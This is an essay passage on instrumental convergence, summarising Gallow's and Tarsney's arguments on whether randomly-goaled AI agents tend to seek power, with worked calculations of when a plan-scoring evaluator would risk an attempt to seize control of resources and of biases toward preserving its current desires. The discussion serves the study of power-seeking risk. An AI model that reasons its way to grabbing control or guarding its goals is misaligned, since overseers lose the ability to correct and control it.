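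In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow grants for the sake of argument that an AI's desires are a random sample from all possible desires. He then asks whether rationality alone makes some choices more likely than others. He counts an act as a convergent means if the AI has a better than 1/n chance of choosing it from n available acts.

He finds biases towards acts that leave less to chance, towards preserving one's present desires, and towards acts that allow more choices later. He finds none towards survival, resources, technology or self-improvement as such. Part of his argument is that something can be worth having without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take.

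This is consistent with the finding that K plans win three quarters of the time on the full menu. Gallow's test concerns single acts, and each of the four plans wins only a quarter of the time, so none of them passes. The K plans win more often as a group because there are three of them.

The bias against chance slightly changes these figures. Suppose each outcome's score is drawn independently from the same normal distribution. H leads to its outcome with certainty, while each K plan is equally likely to lead to either of two outcomes of its own. Averaging two independent scores makes extreme values rarer, so the K plans have the highest expected score less often, and H wins about 30% of the time instead of 25%. If H is the uncertain plan and the K plans are certain, H wins about 21% of the time. With only two plans the bias disappears, and each wins half the time whichever one is uncertain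 (own calculation).

A proposed plan such as "keep control and decide later" brings in the third bias. In an online discussion of his draft, Gallow explained that an act that allows more later choices is part of more contingency plans, which makes it more likely to be chosen, but it also leaves more to chance, which makes it less likely. He said he had no idea which effect would be stronger in a given decision. He also said that the assumption to challenge was his way of assigning probabilities to desires, and asked what distribution his critics would use instead. Anyone who applies a count over scoring rules to a real evaluator also has to say which distribution they would use.

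### When near-absolute power is available

Tarsney wrote partly in response to Gallow and to Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). He defends the idea that power is useful for most goals, even though he proves that no complete ranking by power can predict a random agent's choices in every case.

His explanation is that different agents want different kinds of power. An agent that finds most outcomes nearly ideal mainly wants protection against the few bad ones, while one that finds most outcomes nearly worthless wants to make the few good ones more likely. Suppose the proposed plans include a cash reserve that prevents the worst results and an investment that makes one excellent result more likely. To predict which the evaluator will pick, we would need to know how its scores are spread across outcomes, not just that both plans keep control of the money.

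Tarsney thinks an agent's behavior is easier to predict when it has a good chance of absolute power. If it can bring about any outcome with certainty, no other position can have a higher expected score, whatever the agent wants. Being able to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty is almost as attractive, so an agent may make large sacrifices or take large risks to get it. He expects the argument to be much less useful for prediction in a world like ours, where even the most powerful can't hope for anything close to absolute power and seeking more power is often dangerous.

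A complete plan gives the evaluator no power of this kind, because it leaves nothing to choose later. An evaluator that can select any of the four plans already has absolute power over the four outcomes. Tarsney's argument applies when the menu contains both H and a partial plan to gain control first and choose among all four outcomes later, if the later choice follows the same scoring rule.

Suppose that the attempt to gain control fails with probability q, and that failure scores 0 and success scores 9, the highest of the four scores. Under the original rule, where H scores 5, the evaluator makes the attempt if 9(1 − q) > 5, which means the risk of failure must be below about 44%. If H scores 8, the evaluator accepts a risk of at most 11%. If H scores 9, it hands the resources back at any risk above zero. Across the 24 assignments of the original scores, the evaluator makes the attempt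 under 18 if the risk is below 44%, and under none if it is above 78% (own calculation).

Tarsney doesn't argue that real AI systems will have random goals, and he allows that their values may predictably make them avoid power. He also thinks the exact probability matters less than it might seem, since even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be more than enough reason to worry. The same applies to a short menu that includes a catastrophic plan. If people would refuse to run the system at a 1% risk of selecting that plan, they need to know whether its evaluator keeps the risk below 1%, and they can't learn that from a majority of permutations in either direction.
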